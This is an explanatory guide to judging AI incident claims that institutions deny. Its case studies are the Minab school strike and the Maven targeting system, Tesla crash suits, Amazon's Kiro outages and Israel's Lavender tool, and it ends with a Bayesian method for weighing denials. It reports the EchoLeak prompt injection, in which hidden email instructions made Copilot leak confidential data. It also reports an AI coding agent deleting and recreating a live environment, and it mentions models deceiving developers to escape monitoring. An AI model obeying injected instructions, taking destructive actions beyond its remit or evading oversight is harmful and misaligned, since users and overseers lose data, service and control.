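# Judging disputed AI incident claims when the responsible institution denies them

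## What a disputed AI incident is

A disputed AI incident is a reported event in which someone blames an AI system for harm and the responsible institution does not accept the account. The responsible institution is the military, agency or company that built or used the system and is accountable for it. It may reject the whole story, accept that people were harmed but deny that AI played any part, or say nothing. Journalists, regulators and researchers then have to judge the claim, often long before a court or an official investigator has ruled, and often without the records needed to settle it.

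Some denials are true. People who have suffered harm can mistake its cause. For example, a driver can blame a car's software for their own error.

### Incidents and hazards

Much of the work on this subject starts from two definitions proposed in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. An *AI incident* is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" actual harm. The harm may be to people's health (including mental health), critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An *AI hazard* is an event, such as a near miss, that could plausibly lead to an incident.

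*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as a case study. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot give away confidential data, and Microsoft repaired the flaw after researchers reported it. Under the OECD's wording, EchoLeak was a hazard unless an attacker used it to steal data from at least one real victim, which would make it an incident.

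Perset and Aranda count misuse, and use outside a system's intended purpose, as "use", so a company that replies "the software worked as designed" has not ruled out an incident. The word "indirectly" in the definition covers cases where a person took the last step before the harm. Because an incident requires actual harm, an institution can truthfully deny one while a serious hazard continues.

A year later the OECD turned the definitions into a reporting form. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. The submitter must give a title, a description and supporting material, name the type of harm, and grade its severity on a scale from hazard to disaster. They must also state their own relation to the event (such as affected person, user, employee of the developer or government official) and how the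 AI system relates to the harm, choosing one or more options that include direct cause, contributing factor and human error.

The OECD's reporting form suits undisputed events better than disputed ones. The system's name, its version and the steps to reproduce the event are all optional, although an outsider would want them to check a claim. The form has no separate field for a denial. Governments can also ignore it, since the OECD's policy listing, *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*, gives its status as non-binding.

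Other bodies define an incident differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025, and a comparison of the main definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still shows large differences. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, accepts alleged harms and near harms. The EU's AI Act defines only a "serious incident" and excludes near misses. California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, covers some events that have not yet harmed anyone, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

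These labels have legal consequences. The AI Act gives companies 15 days to notify the authorities of a serious incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. So when a company says an event "was not an incident", it may be disputing the label without disputing the facts. It helps to know which definition the company is using.

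### The parties and what they want

The people and organisations in a dispute each know a different part of the event. More generally, Sidhu and colleagues point out that no single actor can see every sign of harm, because the signs are spread among developers, cloud providers, the businesses that build on a model, and users.

The person harmed or their family knows the outcome firsthand, such as the crash, the stopped benefit payment, or the words on the screen. They seldom know what happened inside the system, and may not know at first that a system was involved. They can gain compensation or a correction, but they risk legal costs and unwanted attention, and the other side can easily question their motives because they may receive money. Their reports still matter because automatic monitoring misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in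 which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were operating incidents at a technical service, so the figure is only a loose guide to injuries or wrongful decisions.

An insider (an employee, a contractor, a soldier) may have seen the test results or the warnings that management received. That knowledge can be excellent but narrow, since an engineer on one team may not know what another team fixed the week before. Insiders risk their jobs by speaking out and, where secrets are involved, prosecution. Some want to prevent further harm and others have a grievance, but their claims can be accurate either way.

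The reporter, who may be a journalist or a researcher at a campaign group, usually knows only what they learn from sources and documents. They gain readers and reputation if the story is true but risk a libel suit if it is false, and competition pushes them to publish early.

The word "company" often covers two organisations, the deployer and the developer. The deployer puts the system to use, and may be a hospital, a police force or an army. It knows what its staff did with the output and whether they overrode it. The developer built the system and knows its versions, training and known faults, but may never see how a customer used it. Both face lawsuits and lost business, and each can try to blame the other. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings outside the company.

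A developer may deny a fault in good faith and be wrong, because it may not understand why its model misbehaved. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering to users. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which could only suggest that several changes had combined badly, though each had looked beneficial alone.

The last party is the authority, which may be a regulator, an accident investigator, a court or a legislature. It can often compel testimony and records that everyone else can only request. It is also slow, and it has interests too. A regulator may have approved the system it now has to examine, and when a military investigates its own strike, the authority is also the institution being accused.

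### Why outsiders find these disputes hard to settle

The first obstacle is that the accused usually holds the logs. An activity log records the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, any files or web pages the system read, and the system's answers and actions. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep complete logs and give them to investigators on request, because other people who report incidents often cannot see them. Logs also expire. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. A person who complains after two months may find that the evidence is gone, even if no one acted in bad faith.

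For example, in a lawsuit over a fatal 2019 crash in Florida, Tesla said it did not have key data from the car, but a hacker working for the plaintiffs then found the data on a chip from the wreck (Thadani and Siddiqui, *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*). Tesla then said the data had been on its own servers all along. The judge did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla's failure to provide the data was intentional, so the case is good evidence of who controls the records but much weaker evidence of concealment.

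A second difficulty is that the system may not behave the same way twice. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, builds its answer piece by piece, each time computing probabilities for what could come next. A setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. When it is above zero, the same question can produce different answers. Even at zero, identical output "is rarely guaranteed", according to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025).

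In tests on several types of chip, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the computed probabilities shifted from run to run. The shift was negligible where a probability was close to 0 or 1, and significant between about 0.2 and 0.8, where no option was a clear favourite. Earlier research summarised in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that long answers vary more than short ones. If a tester asks the same question and gets a harmless answer, the original complaint may therefore still be true. If the tester gets the harmful answer, that proves the system can produce it but doesn't show whether it did so in the alleged incident.

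Updates make this worse because companies change commercial models without announcing it. OpenAI supplies a "fingerprint" that lets users detect a change of configuration, but outsiders can't use it to return to the earlier one. Anyone who tested GPT-4o the day before the April 2025 update would have examined a different system from the one users complained about.

Another problem is that people and software share the decision. A caseworker signs off a score, or an officer acts on a face match, and afterwards the person and the software's maker can blame each other. In Katy, Texas, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver says the car was on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, according to *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026). But the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver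 had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. That finding is strong evidence against the simplest version of the driver's account, but it does not settle the family's lawsuit, which names both Tesla and the driver and alleges that the driver-assistance design was defective.

The law also limits what outsiders may see. In the preamble to the EU's new directive on defective products, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union (2024) accept that people who claim compensation are often at a "significant disadvantage" compared with manufacturers in getting and understanding information. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, but only as much as is necessary and proportionate. To protect trade secrets, they can limit access to documents and hearings to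 a few people or release only redacted copies, so a judge may see evidence that the public never sees.

Under the directive, a court should presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that it has a duty to disclose. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put these rules into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The rules help people who sue over products, but not reporters working to a deadline.

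EchoLeak shows the same limit outside the courtroom. The public advisories described what the flaw did but left out the sensitive details that would explain why Copilot followed the hidden instructions. Official secrecy can make even more information unavailable in military cases, such as the dispute over AI's part in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

### Basic terms for weighing a claim

Four terms recur whenever people try to judge such claims carefully, and an invented case can illustrate them. A patient says that a hospital's triage software, which ranks people by urgency, wrongly put her at the back of the queue and that she got worse while she waited. The hospital denies it.

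A *primary record* is a log, image, document or recording that dates from the event itself. Here it would be the stored urgency score with its time stamp. A nurse's recollection a month later is also evidence, but it is not a primary record. Even a good record may not settle the main dispute. In the Florida case, both sides relied on the same data from the car. Tesla's lawyer said it proved the driver had time to react, and the plaintiffs' lawyer said it proved the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. The data established what the car had detected, but the jury still had to decide how to divide the blame.

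*Independent sources* are sources that did not get their information from one another or from the same origin. Two nurses who each saw the score on the screen are independent, but three newspapers that quote the same nurse count as one source.

The *prior* is the probability a person gives the claim before considering the evidence in hand. In the hospital case, it might rest on how often this software misranks patients and how often complaints of this kind turn out to be right. Good figures for these rates are rare, and incident databases help only partly because they depend heavily on what the press covers.

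The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the patient waited four hours. That could easily happen in a crowded emergency department with or without a software error, so the wait hardly changes the claim's probability. A stored score that put a patient with obvious heart attack symptoms in the lowest category is stronger evidence, because it is much easier to explain if the software failed. People with very different priors can still agree on this, so it helps to judge the evidence separately from the prior. Maintenance records showing that the software was out of service that night would be far more probable if the claim were false, and would count heavily against it.

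## Separating what happened from what AI contributed

The statement "AI caused this" contains at least five claims, and people can agree on some of them while they argue about the rest. It helps to take the statement apart and ask five questions:

1. Did the event occur, and what harm did it do?
2. Who was responsible for it?
3. Was an AI system in use?
4. Did the system's output enter the decision?
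5. Would the harm have happened without it?

Each question needs its own evidence. Witnesses, photographs and burial records can establish that an event occurred. Weapon fragments or contracts can establish who was responsible. Official statements often reveal that an institution uses an AI system, but only in general terms. Investigators usually need the logs from a particular case to find out whether the system's output was used in that decision. No record can directly show whether the harm would have happened without the AI, so investigators have to infer this by comparing cases or by working out what people would otherwise have done.

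Outsiders can therefore often establish from public evidence what happened and who was responsible, but not what the AI contributed, because the responsible institution holds the logs. People can also agree about the event while disputing the AI's role. In the Katy crash, everyone accepts that the car hit the house, and the dispute is over whether the software or the driver was controlling it.

A reader should be less confident in a whole claim than in any uncertain part of it. Suppose she is 95% sure that a strike on a hospital occurred. If each earlier part is true, she is 90% sure that a certain army carried it out, 90% sure that the army was using AI, 50% sure that the AI's output was used in the decision, and 50% sure that the harm would not have happened without it. Her confidence in the full claim should be 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 19%, even though she gives each part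 at least a 50% chance.

### The Minab strike and its death toll

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The strike itself is not in serious doubt. A satellite image from that morning shows the complex undamaged, and videos from later that day show columns of smoke, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Abdollah Karyanipak, who lost two sons, told the newspaper he was waiting outside the school when the first blast threw him backwards. A media organisation with government ties sat in on the interview, which is a reason for some caution, but his account fits the images.

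Witnesses and officials disagree about the time of the strike. The provincial governor put it at around 10:45, while Karyanipak said he arrived at about 11:20, before the first explosion. The discrepancy casts little doubt on whether the strike happened, but it would matter to anyone trying to match the damage to a missile launch record.

Sources disagree on the death toll. In March, Iranian state media gave a figure of at least 175, and The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) attributed the same number to Iran's ambassador to the United Nations. On 9 April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered an earlier count of 168 to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Reports that still say 175 people were killed are therefore using a figure that an Iranian prosecutor has since reduced. Airwars (2026), a group that records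 civilian harm in war, counts at least 157 dead, all identified by name, including 123 children. An older passage in the same record still gives a minimum of 152, because Airwars looks for independent sources for names that come from a government.

### Who fired the missiles

For the first week nobody accepted responsibility. On 7 March Human Rights Watch (2026) noted that neither the United States nor Israel had claimed the strike, and that an Israeli military spokesperson knew of no Israeli strikes in the area. Iran blamed both countries. The same day, President Donald Trump said that Iran had done it and that Iranian munitions were very inaccurate. Anzalone (2026) points out in *UN Report* that he offered no evidence.

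Journalists had already authenticated footage of the ruined school by comparing it with older images of the building when a new video spread on social media on 8 March. Eight munitions experts who reviewed the video said it appeared to show a Tomahawk, a cruise missile fired by the US Navy, hitting a building near the school. The Washington Post reported that only a handful of US allies own Tomahawks and that neither Iran nor Israel does. On 9 March Trump replied that the Tomahawk was "very generic" and that other countries buy it.

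The video is strong evidence of who was responsible, because it is easy to explain if the United States attacked the site and very hard to explain if Iran did. But the missile in the footage hits a neighbouring building, so a viewer still has to infer that the same attack destroyed the school.

Evidence from inside the US government soon helped fill that gap. On 11 March the New York Times reported that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States at fault, possibly because of outdated targeting data. A US official and a second person familiar with the targeting told the Washington Post that the initial inquiry appeared to point to the US military. The official thought the cause was probably an intelligence error about the location.

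The Post's sources agreed less about the error itself. One said the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another said an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but did not know whether the missile had missed the depot or officials had mistaken the school for it. A third recalled confusion about why the building was on the list. The school had once belonged to an Iranian naval base. Satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

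Within two weeks there was strong evidence about whose missile it was, but much less about why the US military had aimed it there.

### AI in the campaign and AI at this site

Critics quickly suspected AI because the US military was planning strikes with the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. Maven gathers surveillance, sensor, logistics and intelligence data into one display for commanders. The US version also uses Anthropic's language model, Claude. The Washington Post reported that, before the war, Maven suggested targets with precise coordinates and ranked them by importance.

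US officials have spoken openly about this in general terms. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said on 11 March that AI tools were helping to sift vast amounts of data, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials also said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, likewise describe Central Command using Claude through Maven in the campaign.

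This evidence shows that an AI system was in use, but none of it concerns the school in particular. When the Post asked whether AI had played a role in the strike, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office referred the question to Central Command, which declined to comment because the investigation was still open.

The scale of Maven's use makes it more likely that it had some part in the Minab decision, but the site could plausibly have come from an older target list. The United States had been compiling targets in Iran for decades. A former senior defence official warned the Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved, and said he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list. Another source said that planners had added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, but it was not clear whether the school was one of them. Software could have proposed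 the school if it was a new target, but if it was an old one, Maven may have done no more than display it.

### "Humans, not AI"

Semafor, a news site, published a more definite answer on 18 March. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign. They blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists.

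According to the sources, the base at Minab would have been a *deliberate target*, one that planners choose in advance rather than one that appears during the fighting. Central Command keeps such targets on a list that military lawyers examine. Human reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can request a check with image-analysis software, which compares satellite pictures pixel by pixel to look for changes. The sources did not know whether anyone had asked for that check at Minab.

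If the process works this way, the AI tool best suited to spotting a new wall or a playground would have run only after a person had noticed something wrong. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake, since an internet search could have found the school. He may be right about what a better system could do, but his argument concerns a check that may never have taken place, and it doesn't establish what Maven displayed to the people who approved this strike.

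Much of the article is inference from normal practice, such as the claims that the site "would have been" a deliberate target and that the compound was "likely" on the old list. People who know the process well can make good inferences, but these are weaker evidence than a record from the day, especially in a campaign that moved much faster than earlier ones. Albergotti's conclusion that the early suspicion of AI "turned out to be wrong" is stronger than his sources' knowledge of this case supports.

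### The analyst's note

Later reporting supported the view that the error began with people and old databases. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the Minab site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry.

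The official database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff can also check the intelligence behind a target through an optional procedure called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. It remains unclear whether anyone at Central Command carried it out for Minab.

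The Decoder adds, citing the New York Times, that the images used were seven years old. If so, their age can't be the whole explanation, because images from about 2019 would already have shown the separating wall and the play area. Either nobody looked at them closely or the people who did trusted the database label more than the images.

CNN gave a different account on 7 July, reporting that users had ignored warnings from military intelligence systems that the information about the target was out of date. In the other account, the correction never arrived. Both could be true, since the correction was a note about the school and the warnings could have been automatic ones about the entry's age. But the accounts have different implications for AI, because a reviewer who never saw a warning may have trusted the software too much, while one who dismissed a warning can't have been relying on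 the software to catch the problem.

Official statements added little during these months. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Cooper said on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Airwars interprets the statement more narrowly, as linking the attack to US strikes on the neighbouring military base, and notes that as of June the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm. In early July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the government had still not directly accepted blame, although an official said the military almost immediately had evidence that the school site had been struck.

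### The September reports

Two accounts appeared within days of each other in September. The first was a report by the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, dated 14 September. The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that US forces carried out the strike and that it was an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime. That standard of proof is lower than a criminal conviction requires. The mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, according to Shalev.

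Anzalone opens his account by writing that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building", which a reader could easily misunderstand. The mission concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, but not that the people who chose the building knew it was a school. It found that they had been reckless, meaning that they were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and went ahead without adequate checks. The mission also noted that credible civil society groups thought the most likely explanation was verification failures, including reliance on outdated intelligence.

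The United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not adequately verify it, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), which carries a Reuters report on the findings. This complicates the account that the target came from an old list. Albergotti describes the base as a fixed site that planners had selected long before, and writes that military AI is currently designed mostly to help with unknown or moving targets. If a tip about a person prompted the strike, software may have had a larger part in it than his sources assumed. The findings, as Reuters and Anzalone report them, do not mention AI, so they strengthen the case for US responsibility but do not establish what AI contributed.

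On 18 September Bloomberg published its own investigation, which drew on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased internal review. They described a "cascade of preventable failures" that included gaps in information about the site, cuts to civilian-protection staff and an overreliance on AI.

Two days later, Erfan (2026) retold the story in a partisan newsletter under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The headline overstates the reporting he describes. The Pentagon had not publicly blamed anything, and its spokesperson said only that the incident was still under investigation. The officials had named AI as one of several causes.

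The body of Erfan's article is more careful than its headline. By his account, Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one, and no civilian-protection official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. With Maven, staff built and checked target lists in minutes, which had once taken hours. Some at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

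Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Erfan treats this as a sign that the company was repairing the gap that contributed to the strike. The change shows that Palantir thought such a check was possible and worth having. But a company may add a safeguard after a disaster whether or not the lack of one helped cause it, so the change is only modest evidence that the missing check contributed to the February strike.

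The 2019 note also appears in Erfan's summary of Bloomberg, but it would be unwise to count this as independent confirmation of the Los Angeles Times report. The Decoder mentions that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the target database, was answering questions from Bloomberg, so the two reports may share an origin.

The Pentagon's report could resolve much of this. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, and Central Command has held it since, according to members of Congress cited in a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. On 13 July, lawmakers demanded its release (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). It was still unpublished in late September, and there was no public sign of its release by early December.

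### Whether the two explanations contradict each other

"Humans, not AI" and "overreliance on AI" mostly explain different failures. Albergotti's sources describe how a wrong entry got onto the target list and stayed there. Bloomberg's officials also describe why nobody caught it in the final days. Relying too much on software is something people do, so an analyst could have left the entry out of date and hurried colleagues could then have trusted Maven to find the mistake. The OECD's reporting form lets a submitter record this combination by selecting both "human error" and "contributing factor" for the same event.

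The explanations do conflict if "not AI" means that AI made no difference. Testing that stronger claim requires a precise account of how software can contribute to a harm.

Software may work from *stale input data*, meaning information that was once correct but no longer is. The Minab entry is an example, because the building had once been part of a naval base. A program can process such an entry as its designers intended and still produce the coordinates of a school. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that AI systems in the war largely performed as programmed, while the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Even if that is true, AI could still have contributed to the strike, and the OECD's definition would then count the strike as an AI incident.

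People may also show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking, or to assume that nothing is wrong because it gave no warning. Approving a target because Maven ranked it highly would be one example. The staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence would be another, if that expectation led them to check less. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was founding director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, warned in Albergotti's article that people could come to rely too heavily on machines' output and cut short their own checks.

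Whether any of this caused the deaths depends on what "cause" means. A *but-for cause* is a factor without which the harm would not have happened. A *contributory cause* is a factor that made the harm more likely, though other factors were also needed. Staff cuts, an old database and a hurried review could each be a contributory cause of the same strike.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that reviewers with several hours would catch a stale entry 60% of the time, while reviewers with minutes and a finished list from the software would catch it 20% of the time. The chance of a mistaken strike then doubles from 40% to 80%, so the faster process is a contributory cause. But of every 80 mistaken strikes under the fast process, 40 would have happened under the slow one too, assuming extra time never makes a reviewer worse. In any single case, there would be an even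 chance that the faster process made the difference. An official who says the strike might well have happened anyway and a critic who says the software doubled the danger could therefore both be right.

The answer also depends on what "without AI" means. Without Maven, the military might have struck far fewer targets on the first day and given each one more attention. AI's contribution could then be large even if no software ever recommended the school. Alternatively, commanders ordered to launch an overwhelming assault might have used the old lists anyway and rushed the checks by hand, and then removing Maven might have changed nothing or made matters worse. Albergotti in effect makes a third comparison, with a better AI system that searches public sources for signs of a school. People who seem to disagree about the facts of Minab may instead be comparing it with different alternatives.

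### Evidence that would settle AI's part

Several records could separate these possibilities. Most of them, if they exist, would be in the hands of the Pentagon or Palantir.

| Record | Would suggest that AI contributed | Would suggest that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| History of the target entry | Maven proposed the building, or moved it up the list shortly before the war | An analyst entered it years earlier and a planner selected it by hand |
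| Maven's activity logs | Reviewers approved the entry from Maven's display without opening recent images | Maven showed a warning about old data and a reviewer dismissed it |
| Time spent on review | A few minutes, far less than for similar targets in earlier campaigns | Several hours, including a comparison of old and new images |
| Interviews with reviewers | They skipped a check because they thought that the software had done it | They skipped it because of orders or a lack of staff, and expected nothing from Maven |

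The entry's history is probably the most informative evidence, since it would show whether a machine recommended the site. But it would not be enough to rule out a contribution from the software. Even if an analyst chose the building in 2010, a reviewer could have approved it in 2026 because Maven did not flag it.

Automation bias could explain a two-minute check, but understaffing or pressure from above could explain it equally well, so investigators would also need the interviews. Investigators have already spoken to service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, so the unpublished report may already contain some of their accounts.

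Investigators could also look at strikes beyond Minab. One month into the war, 13,000 targets had been struck, according to O'Connor. The Pentagon could sample these targets and count how many had out-of-date entries, then compare targets that Maven recommended with targets from the older lists, and quick reviews with slow ones. If out-of-date entries got through much more often when the review was quick and relied on Maven, AI-assisted speed would be a likely contributor at Minab as well. If the rates were similar, the old database would look like the main problem. The comparison would need some care because planners may have given the hardest targets the longest reviews.

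## How much weight a denial carries

Until records like these come out, readers have to weigh the report of harm against the responsible institution's reply. An institution that did nothing wrong will deny the accusation, but one at fault has strong reason to deny it too. A denial is therefore useful evidence only to the extent that the institution would have been less likely to issue it if the accusation were true.

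### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change someone's opinion. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The rule is then a single multiplication:

*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds.

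The numbers in this example are invented. A newspaper reports that a benefits agency's software wrongly stopped people's payments. Before seeing the report, a reader would have given this claim a 20% chance of being true. The reader thinks the newspaper would be five times as likely to publish the report if the claim were true as if it were false, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 1.25, a probability of about 56%.

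The agency then calls the report false and says nothing more. This is a *blanket denial*, one that gives outsiders nothing to check. The reader thinks the agency would issue it 90% of the time if the claim were true and 98% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.92, so the probability that the claim is true falls only to 53%. The exact figures don't matter much here, since the probability would still be about 50% even if the agency would deny a true claim only 80% of the time.

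Suppose the agency had instead published logs showing that staff stopped the payments by hand before the software was installed. This is a *checkable denial*, because it states facts or releases records that outsiders can test. An agency at fault would seldom take that risk, so the reader thinks it would reply this way 10% of the time if the claim were true and 50% if it were false. The likelihood ratio of 0.2 lowers the probability to 20%, which cancels the effect of the newspaper's report before anyone has tested the logs. The probability should then fall further if the logs prove genuine and rise again if they prove false.

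A blanket denial can even count against an institution that usually produces its records. If the agency publishes logs in half of the cases where it is innocent, it can't also issue a blanket denial in 98% of them. Suppose it issues one in 45% of those cases and in 85% of the cases where it is at fault. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.9, and a blanket denial raises the probability that the agency is at fault from 56% to 70%.

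### Kinds of reply

Institutions also reply in ways that are not outright denials.

| Reply | What the institution does | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket denial | Calls the report false and gives nothing to check | Which part is false, and why |
| Checkable denial | States facts or releases records that outsiders can test | Anything those facts do not cover |
| Denial of cause | Accepts the event but denies that AI caused it | Whether AI contributed |
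| Dispute over description | Accepts that a tool exists but rejects the reporter's name for it | What the tool does and how people used it |
| Refusal to comment | Answers the inquiry but not the question | Everything in the report |
| Silence | Does not answer | Everything, including whether anyone looked into it |

A single reply often mixes several of these, so it helps to compare the reply with the report one claim at a time. Readers tend to remember an angry tone or a phrase like "entirely false" and assume the institution denied the whole story.

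### Amazon and the Kiro outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business. Four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption in December. According to GeekWire, they said that engineers had let Kiro, a coding tool that can act on its own, change a system, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

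Amazon answered in a blog post that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the interruption had affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it.

Amazon mainly disputed the cause. It did not deny that Kiro made the change or that it deleted the environment. It called the interruption "brief" but gave no figure to replace the 13 hours. According to Gizmodo, Amazon had also told the Financial Times that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", thereby conceding that they were.

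Amazon's main argument was that the same problem "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". That may be true, but as Gizmodo points out, no person made this error. An engineer with the same excessive permissions might have looked at the fault and chosen a smaller repair. By Amazon's account, Kiro could not have done the damage without those permissions, which makes them a contributory cause, but Kiro's choice could be another. To support "not AI", Amazon would have to show that a person would probably have done the same thing, and it offered no evidence of that.

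A company spokesperson said that Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action" by default, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. Customers can check this default on their own copies, but they can't check how Amazon's engineers had set up theirs that day or whether anyone approved the deletion.

Amazon used its strongest language about the second outage, writing that the claim that "a second event impacted AWS is entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon. If so, the newspaper made a real error in naming the wrong division, but a reader of the denial could easily conclude that there was no second event. The denial also did not address whether an AI tool was involved in that event.

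GeekWire also notes that the original article already included Amazon's "user error" defence. The blog post added details about the service and the region, but a reader who had already weighed the defence should not count it again just because Amazon repeated it more forcefully.

A similar dispute followed in March, after four serious incidents hit Amazon's shopping website in one week. Roytburg (2026) recounts in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the Financial Times had seen two versions of an internal document. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. They may have deleted it to hide AI's role, or because it was wrong.

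Amazon replied in a post that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that the newspaper had corrected some of its original claims. It said the cause of that one incident was "unrelated to AI", but in the same post it explained that an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". If the engineer would not otherwise have made the mistake, the AI tool contributed to the incident, even though a person took the last step and Amazon's systems let the damage spread. Amazon may therefore be right about how many incidents involved AI but wrong that the cause of this one was unrelated to AI.

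### The Israeli military and Lavender

In April 2024 two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published accounts from unnamed intelligence officers who said the military used a tool called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The Guardian's article drew on the same sources, so it is not independent confirmation. According to UPI (2024), the Guardian reported that the military had used Lavender to identify 37,000 alleged Hamas targets. Fortune (2024) reported that officers said they spent only seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, but it could not verify their accounts. According to Ynet, the officers also said the military approved wide use of Lavender after a random sample suggested it was 90% accurate.

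The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) sent the Guardian a long reply. Its firmest statement on AI was that the military used no AI that "identifies terrorist operatives" and none that tried to predict who might be one. The IDF said Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and it rejected the claim of "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes".

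| What the officers claimed | The IDF's reply | What the IDF did not deny |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marks suspected militants | It is "simply a database" that produces "layers of information" on operatives | That the tool exists and that analysts use it when they look for targets |
| Officers treated its output as a list of targets | "This is not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack" | That it lists suspected operatives, whom analysts can then approve |
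| They spent seconds on each person | Analysts "must conduct independent examinations" | How long the examinations took in practice |
| It marked 37,000 people and was 90% accurate | No answer on either figure | Both figures |

In the third row, the IDF responded to the officers' account of what they did by describing what its directives require, a common feature of official replies. Both accounts could be accurate if officers broke the rules or followed them perfunctorily.

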